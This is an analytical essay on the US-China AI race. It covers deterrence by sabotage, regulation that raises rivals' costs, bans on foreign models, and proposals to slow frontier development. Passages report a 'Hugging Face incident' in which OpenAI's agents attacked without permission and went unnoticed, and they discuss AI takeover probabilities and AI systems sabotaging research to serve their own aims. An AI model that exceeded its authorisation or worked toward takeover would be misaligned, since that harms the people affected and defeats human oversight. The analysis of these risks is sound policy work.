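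Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this to slicing a salami. Each advance is too small to justify an attack, but together they add up to what the rival wanted to prevent. MIRI adds that a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a red line around automated research would have to cover a lot of ordinary development. MIRI also says the plan is circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

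Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has wanted to test the threshold. A rival can also learn from the early steps of sabotage that it has gone too far.

Vague threats work better against some acts than others. A country that brings down another's power grid knows it has done something extreme, even if it doesn't know exactly where the threshold was. But a developer that lets AI do a little more of its research each month never takes a single step that is clearly extreme. Vague threats might still discourage a deliberate rush to full automation, but they give little guidance to a country that is moving towards it gradually.

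The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how fast AI might advance. MIRI says a recursion might finish too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if that proved wrong. Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that there will be a single moment to respond to, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, MAIM has no usable threshold, but states also have less reason to attack, because they have less to fear from a sudden leap.

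### Can the damage outlast the repairs?

The threat of sabotage deters most reliably if the sabotage would make the rival's project fail. MIRI doubts that it can. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a copy saved before an attack. Different organisations run the data centres and use different equipment, so an attack is unlikely to reach them all before someone notices. In the simulated crises that the essay's writer took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. That is weak evidence, since the players were guessing too.

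Critics of MAIM at RAND think even bombing would fall short. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He made this point earlier with Rehman and Mueller in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary on MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on the supply of chips, which they say powerful states could interrupt for months or years. Delaney mentions that a state could do damage that repairs wouldn't fix by tampering with a rival's model, or convincingly claiming to have done so, because the rival might then be afraid to use that model for anything military.

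The best-known real case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates the damage at about 11% of the centrifuges the worm could have affected.

Estimates of the delay differ widely. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years, but that some experts were sceptical because enrichment had recovered. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the worm was not very effective and might on balance have helped Iran.

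If Iran had never replaced the 11%, work that would have taken two years would have taken about three months longer. To reach the higher estimate of 18 months, one has to count other effects, such as the time engineers spent looking for the fault or the expansion that Iran put off. Anyone estimating the effect of sabotage on an AI project would have the same difficulty, because confusion may cause more delay than broken equipment and is much harder to measure.

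Stuxnet didn't end the programme under either estimate, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter such attacks. A state considering sabotage of American or Chinese AI faces a nuclear-armed and far more dangerous opponent.

### How a one-off setback fades

Even successful sabotage adds only temporarily to a leader's lead. In the catch-up model, a tenth of the gap leaks to the follower each month, and with the numbers used earlier the gap settles at 5 units of progress. Suppose the leader secretly destroys 6 units of the follower's progress, so that the gap jumps to 11. The follower now has more to copy, and it recovers. After $t$ months, the extra gap is

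$$6e^{-0.1t}$$

Half of it is gone in about seven months. The table also shows how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped at each point to work on safety.

| Months since the attack | Extra gap | Catch-up time if the leader halts then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0 | 6.9 months |
| 0 | 6 | 11.6 months |
| 7 | 3.0 | 9.6 months |
| 14 | 1.5 | 8.3 months |
| 24 | 0.5 | 7.5 months |

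To keep the extra 6 units, the leader would have to destroy 0.6 units every month, more than the 0.5 the follower produces through its own research. The follower would also be improving its defences. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each side may run out of methods as the other fixes its weaknesses.

Destroying chips would slow the follower until it replaced them. If an attack halved the follower's own pace for a year, the extra gap would peak at about 1.7 units and then fade in the same way. As with export controls, the actual effect would probably be larger than the model's estimate.

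An attack on the leader has a more lasting effect. Suppose a dangerous level of ability is 24 units away, and the follower destroys 3 units of the leader's progress. The leader now needs 27 months instead of 24 to reach that level, and the delay doesn't fade, because the leader has nobody to copy from. In practice the delay would be somewhat shorter, since engineers can usually redo work faster than they did it the first time. The follower's relative gain is temporary, because the gap shrinks from 5 units to 2 and then widens again as the leader pulls away.

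So sabotage is better at postponing dangerous AI than at winning a race, which suits MAIM's purpose more than that of a state trying to get ahead. But a delay of a few months helps only if someone makes use of it, and a state that suspects its rival of sabotage might spend the time preparing to retaliate.

### Will the victim hold back?

A threat of sabotage won't deter a country that loses nothing by ignoring it. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. MIRI adds that a delay isn't much of a deterrent if leaders believe that winning means permanent dominance and losing means subjugation. To deter them, a rival would have to threaten things they value more than their AI projects, which is much closer to threatening war.

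Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A country that expects attacks has to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends. These are real benefits, but they only support the claim that the threat makes racing more expensive, which is weaker than the claim that no power would dare to try.

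The country making the threat also has to be willing to carry it out. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think the prospect of retaliation could deter the sabotage. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

In a nuclear stand-off, the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant each side is to strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model of the AI race and finds that a worse potential catastrophe doesn't make a country more reluctant to deploy AGI first. In the model, the rival may deploy anyway, so waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. This finding depends on the second country being completely dominated and unable to retaliate. A credible threat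 of sabotage would change the result, because a country that rushed ahead could then lose its project.

A country might be more willing to slow its AI projects under threat of sabotage if its rival slowed down too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, but might accept a joint slowdown.

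Assuming the United States is in the lead, Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but 25% is high for a course of events that might include attacks on American territory.

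### War, mistaken blame and hidden projects

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage threats. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high if the US government races for dominance. MAIM might reduce one catastrophic risk by increasing another. Delaney notes that whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and whether anyone can solve alignment without a long pause.

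Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They are partly right, because a frightened state doesn't need a doctrine to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect sabotage to become more acceptable as governments understand the stakes. That would make retaliation less likely, so more attacks would be worthwhile.

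Mistaken blame could start a conflict that nobody chose. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the project is wrecked whoever did it. But the victim will still want to know whom to punish, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods or act with no clear operator. The Hugging Face incident shows how this might happen. OpenAI's agents attacked without permission, and the company didn't notice for more than a week. If the target had been a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing might reasonably have taken the attack for American sabotage.

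Sabotage could damage safety work too. Safety researchers use the same chips and models as their colleagues and would lose them in the same attack, so a developer that spends six months rebuilding doesn't gain six months of safety research. Tampering with a model's training might also introduce faults that its developers don't know about. If an AI system misbehaved, its developers might blame a foreign attack when the real cause was their own training.

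Where data centres are built affects how far an attack might spread. Delaney suggests that governments that want MAIM to work should put them away from cities and other important infrastructure, so that fewer people would die in an attack. Companies are also building data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attack on an overseas data centre would also be an attack on the country that hosts it.

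Researchers at RAND would rather make attacks on AI projects pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's projects, and to protect their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, without slowing progress. Barnett and Scher favor a verified international agreement to halt dangerous development, which would need many of the same inspections as MAIM.

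The worked example shows that resilience has drawbacks. Rivals have less reason to attack a country's projects once they are well hidden and protected, because an attack has little chance of success. But hardening data centres takes years, and until it is finished, a rival can see that it is losing its chance to stop the project. The years of construction could therefore be more dangerous than the years before or after them. Hidden projects are also harder for outside auditors to examine, and harder to include in any later agreement to slow down.

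## Regulation that slows a competitor

A company can legally ask a government for rules that will cost a competitor more than they cost the company itself, whereas sabotaging the competitor would be a crime. Such rules may also make AI safer, so the company's motive is hard to judge. Governments can also write rules against foreign developers, or repeal domestic rules so their own developers can go faster.

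### How a rule for everyone can favour one firm

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing loses money from the start and pays off only later, if at all. Raising competitors' costs can pay off at once, because the competitors then sell less and the large firm can raise its price or take their customers. It may also be nearly free. For example, a compulsory product standard costs little to a firm that already meets it.

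In their model, the strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the large firm's own cost per unit. Suppose a rule adds $\Delta c$ to the smaller firms' cost of making one more unit. If the large firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

$$\Delta p = \frac{\Delta c}{1 + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{\eta(1-s)}}$$

Here $s$ is the large firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy $\varepsilon$% less and the smaller firms try to sell $\eta$% more. If $s$ is 60%, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 2, a rule that costs the smaller firms $9 a unit raises the price by $4. The large firm gains if the rule costs it less than $4 a unit.

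Safety rules mostly impose fixed costs, such as an annual audit, which don't depend on how much a firm sells. Suppose a rule costs every developer $25 million a year. If the small developer in the table closes, the leader wins half of its sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit.

| | Leader | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Cost of the rule, as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 12.5% |
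| Profit before the rule | $1,000 million | $20 million |
| Profit after the rule, if both stay | $975 million | −$5 million |
| Profit after the small developer closes | $1,015 million | 0 |

The leader ends up $15 million better off, even though the rule raises its costs too. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can gain from such a rule even when its rival is identical. Suppose two firms each earn 40 before fixed costs of 20, and either would earn 90 alone. If a rule adds 21 to each firm's fixed costs, both lose money if they both stay. If one leaves, the other makes a profit of 49 instead of 20. A firm that lobbies for such a rule risks being the one that leaves.

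### Whom the state laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three spare small developers most of the cost. The first, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which would take roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips most of a year. These developers must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

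New York's RAISE Act originally used computing power to decide which developers counted as large, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Illinois law has the same two thresholds but asks more of large developers. From 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year, and they share the state agency's administrative costs (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

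The small developer in the example would therefore avoid most of the $25 million. The burden is heaviest for a company that has just crossed the threshold, because $25 million is 5% of $500 million in revenue but only 0.05% of $50 billion. The fines are regressive in the same way, since Illinois caps them at $1 million for a first violation, whatever the company's size.

California's legislature also found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The law therefore requires them to do roughly what they were already doing, while a large company without a framework has to create one. This fits Salop and Scheffman's product standard example, except that the disadvantaged competitors are other large companies.

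Sparing small firms leaves a safety gap, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a very capable model and avoid most of the duties. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need another law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

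Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics from different political camps accuse Anthropic of something close to this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the company supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, such as making everyone adopt the tests and audits it already uses. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, argues that big AI companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports similar suspicions from members of Congress and quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

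A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 suggests a different kind of self-interest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the bill might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release, and that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much stronger. A weak federal law that replaces stricter state laws would protect all the leading developers from the government, but it would do little to hold back smaller competitors.

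Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, added that the text didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and thinks it misses the bill's central flaw. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has since promised to revise the bill.

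A company that sincerely fears AI and one that wants to burden its competitors might support many of the same rules, so the rules a company has opposed are better evidence of its motives.

- **Anthropic** objected in July 2024 to California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, and then endorsed SB 53. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls SB 53 far weaker.
- **OpenAI** told the federal government in March 2025 that state rules could hurt competitiveness and national security, according to Abiri. In 2026 it backed the Illinois law, which an industry trade group opposed (Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*).

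Both companies' records fit a preference for moderate rules that they can easily meet. That preference is good for business, but it is also compatible with real concern about safety. Neither company has pushed consistently for the strictest rules available, as a company might if it mainly wanted to crush smaller competitors.

Lobbying figures show how much the companies care, but not what they asked for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

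Campaign spending indicates that Anthropic and OpenAI are not working together to keep everyone else out, at least in elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group. Leading the Future, a group with links to OpenAI, attacked a New York candidate whom Anthropic's allies supported, and he lost.

Frontier AI would probably have few competitors even without safety rules. Vipra and Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market tends towards monopoly because a leading model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for one more customer. Spending $25 million on compliance is a minor obstacle next to a training run that costs billions. Vipra and Korinek still want regulators to watch for strategic lobbying, which a dominant company can use to stay dominant.

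### Lawsuits between developers

A lawsuit can also raise a competitor's fixed costs, and it doesn't require persuading a legislature. Hviid and Olczak's list of methods includes vexatious litigation, meaning suits brought mainly to harm the defendant rather than to right a wrong.

The best-known suit between AI developers is Elon Musk's against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and later asked a federal court to stop it from becoming a for-profit company while the case continued. The judge refused that request in March 2025. OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down, and completed its restructuring that October.

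The suit therefore failed to block the change at OpenAI, though the company had to pay legal fees and its managers lost time to the case. The judge's refusal to block the change doesn't show that Musk's motive was commercial, because a founder could sincerely object to it. Suing a competitor is less useful for gaining a lead when several companies are close together, because both sides spend money and time on the case while Google and Anthropic can carry on working.

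### Bans on foreign models

A government that wants to hold back a foreign developer can ban its products, either for everyone in the country (a market ban) or only for public bodies and their contractors (a procurement ban). American developers can lose from such rules too. In 2025 India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. China requires providers of generative AI to pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values", and an American company would have trouble meeting the second requirement.

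On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

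A ban would cost some of these users a lot. At the July 2026 prices given earlier, a company that needs a billion output tokens a month would pay $420,000 more a year if it had to switch from Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Fable. It could choose an American open model instead, but in early December the best of these was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

The Chinese developers might lose much less, because American companies can often run the Chinese open-weight models without paying for them. A ban therefore deprives the developers of influence and useful feedback more than income. It also does nothing to slow research in China. The case for a ban rests mainly on security, such as the possibility of hidden faults in a model that runs a power grid. A procurement ban covers the most sensitive uses and does much less harm than a market ban. American developers of closed models would gain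 customers from either ban.

### Deregulating to go faster

A government can also try to widen its lead by repealing rules at home. American politicians usually justify this by pointing to China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2026, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but require audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

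In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true. A lead has to last, which Abiri doubts because AI advances spread quickly. Safety rules have to slow developers enough to matter. And the security gained by being first has to outweigh the new dangers of releasing AI with few safeguards, such as easier cyberattacks, wider access to biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

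On the second point, Abiri relies largely on research into environmental rules, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI developers may be more sensitive to delay than factories are, so this is only indirect evidence.

The title refers to how each country's deregulation gives the other a reason to deregulate. In 2023, China dropped a proposal to require generative AI services to get a licence before launch, though it kept its controls on content. Abiri sees this as an example of the same pattern, but acknowledges that Beijing's motives are hard to establish from public documents.

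### What safety rules cost

If safety rules cost developers very little, repealing them can't produce much of a lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million to do similar work, and expected its next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity mattered more, and suggested 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

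If America can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in costs reduces the advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks decisions about chip exports matter far more. He also thinks safety rules might lengthen the American lead, for example by making developers protect their model weights from theft. His cost estimate covers only rules for the developers of large models. He is more worried about laws like Colorado's AI Act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination.

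Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on Strange Loop Canon, replies that the direct cost of regulation understates how much it slows companies, because every extra approval slows down the people around it. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by much more than 2.5%. Rules may also put off talented young researchers, and rules tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008.

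The catch-up model shows how much the outcome depends on which side of this disagreement is right. The table assumes that the United States starts with a six-month lead and a sixfold advantage in compute, and that rules slow only the leader.

| Slowdown in the leader's research | Lead once it settles | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 1% | 6.0 months (about a day less) | 9.0 months |
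| 10% | 5.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 25% | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

A 2% rise in the cost of compute would slow research by about 1%, which would shorten a lead by a day, too little to notice. Krishnan's objection matters if the real slowdown is 10% or more. His Facebook example doesn't establish that, because it gives the size of a department and not the delay the department causes.

The state laws support Alexander's view for now. California lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases a model, and none of the three laws makes developers wait for a regulator's approval. A licensing system could be much slower. Krishnan accepts that transparency rules, whistleblower protections and testing before release can be useful. He mainly asks people to argue about particular rules instead of regulation in general.

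### Damage to safety rules

Rules that favour established companies may leave the public dependent on a few of them. Having fewer competitors can help safety in some ways. In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", more teams usually meant more danger, and Vipra and Korinek note that a company with little competition has less reason to rush a release. But they also expect a concentrated industry to have more influence over its regulators, and a fault in one widely used AI model could cause damage across the economy.

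Suspicion of the companies' motives can also discredit rules that would work. Karpf and Carney both attack Anthropic's role in writing rules, and voters who agree with them may reject the rules too. Outside audits are an example. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. Karpf doubts that even well-meaning evaluators would stay independent if they sat among Anthropic's employees, earned a fifth as much and could apply for a job there. Governments could address part of this concern by hiring the auditors themselves and billing developers.

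A government that treats rules as a handicap in a race has a reason to keep weakening them. When New York adopted California's definition of a large developer, it also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster. Illinois then required audits, so states don't always settle on the weakest version. The pressure to weaken rules is stronger between rival countries, because neither can count on the other to keep its own. Rivals will also be suspicious of a leader that proposes to slow everyone down, since a limit that takes effect while it is ahead helps it stay ahead.

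## Spending a lead on slower, safer development

Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI invites that suspicion. He wants American developers to slow down while Anthropic is at or near the front, and he wants Washington to keep chips from China so that those developers can do so without losing their lead. The plan only works if the leader uses its lead to improve safety.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI research had accelerated sharply since about the summer because AI was doing more of it, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

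1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
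3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it negotiates with China.

The second essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to help build later ones. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh.

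### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. It has also adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days and delayed the long first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could get longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the waits would add up to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the total would be 12 to 18 months at most.

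When models improve faster, a waiting period leaves the newest permitted model further behind the newest model overall. The table shows this gap in capability for the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, in which ability rises sharply towards month 24. The last row is a proposal from the AI Futures Project.

| Minimum age of a model used for AI research | Shortfall at month 0 | Shortfall at month 23 |
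|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 32% |
| 60 days | 8% | 66% |
| 90 days | 11% | 75% |
| 9 months | 27% | 90% |

Anthropic's promise therefore requires little of it now and would require much more during an explosion, when the company would also be most tempted to break it. Delaying the training run is a bigger sacrifice, though Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost much.

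### Objections from Beijing and from sceptics

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the same article, Chinese technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

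Both descriptions are accurate, though Amodei can reply that the controls protect the United States if China refuses to cooperate. Some cooperation is possible even with the controls in place, since the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Some American critics doubt there is much to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, published before either essay, Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code showed only that the technology was helpful. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is a partial answer. From the other side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

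Critics of industry self-regulation object that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic did so in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Amodei partly accepts this objection, since he asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

### Four rules a government could impose

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways for the US government to slow its own developers. The numbers are examples.

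| Option | Rule | What auditors must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Staff can still make existing models more efficient |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for open safety research | How the company uses its chips | Most of the extra time comes at lower levels of ability |
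| Age limit | Only models at least nine months old may assist AI research | Which models do which work | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | Anything that affects the risk | The result depends on the assessors' judgement |

The compute floors leave 5% of compute for making AI more capable. A company might try to get around them by labelling capability research as safety research, so the group would require companies to publish the results of all the research they label as safety work. A company that cheated would pay for the chips but share the benefit with all its competitors. The group would start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the publication rules worked. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train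 on their customers' data. Otherwise they could get an outside firm to do the research and count the compute it used as customer use.

The age limit has the most effect when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that AI will soon transform research lose little by accepting it. The public would also get each model before it was used to develop its successors. And it would take longer for AI systems to become capable enough to sabotage research or train the next model to serve their own aims.

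The group thinks a risk cap would be best if a government could run it well. The regulator would average several outside assessors' estimates of each company's risk. A company could then go faster by choosing safer methods, and one that caught its model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it. However, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are harder to abuse because they apply equally to all companies.

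To illustrate the cap, the group imagines that AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap reduces the chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group chose these figures as examples and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment is. Surveys of AI researchers have found much lower median estimates of the danger, from 5% to 10%.

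Even if assessors measured risk perfectly, a 1% cap would allow a lot of it. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together run a 42% risk over 18 months and a 60% risk over 30 months. The cap makes AI reasonably safe only if companies stay well below it most of the time.

### Slowing a follower that copies

A slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to copy or steal. The newsletter piece *America First* suggests that slowing American development alone might slow progress worldwide without a treaty. Its writer calls this speculation and asks for measurements of how much each foreign model depends on American ones.

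If the leader in the catch-up model cuts its pace by a quarter, it reaches the dangerous level in month 32 instead of month 24. The follower, with less to copy, gets there in month 35 instead of month 29. Both countries have more than six extra months before reaching that level, but the lead shrinks from five months to just over three.

But the choice of rule matters when the follower keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% and adds a follower with weaker safety research. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. When only the leader adopts a rule, the results are:

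| Leader's rule | Chance of catastrophe from either country's AI |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Risk cap | 97% |
| Age limit | 87% |
| Compute floors (5% for capability research, 25% for safety) | 41% |

The risk cap and the age limit make the leader's own AI safer. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower can catch up when its systems are very capable and poorly understood. The compute floors instead spread the delay over the whole period. This finding is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's view that late slowdowns are best, at least if China doesn't slow down too. It depends on Gan's settings and on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country finishes, for example because that country can then protect everyone.

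### How much safety a year can buy

Extra time reduces risk only if safety research uses it well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a government with a year to spend can promise. The government wants to keep the total risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month and to delay no level of ability by more than 12 months.

In Gan's scenario, which again uses the AI Futures Project's figures, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Its risk therefore has to halve about 5.8 times. If a developer put all of its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. Write $a$ for the true productivity as a share of the assumed one. The research then takes at least

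$$T_{\min} = \frac{5.8 \times 2.9}{a} \approx \frac{17}{a} \text{ months}$$

The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 it can spare. If $a$ is below about 0.57, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a plan that works if $a$ is at least 0.69:

1. For a year, the developer freezes its AI's ability and puts all of its compute into safety research.
2. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so this takes an eighth of its chips instead of half.
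3. It puts the rest into safety research until it reaches the final level.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get over five years. But they get nothing for the first 30 months, and the model assumes that the company quadruples its compute every year, which it could hardly do without revenue. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version with only 7.5 months of pure safety work also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose about 4% of the five-year value.

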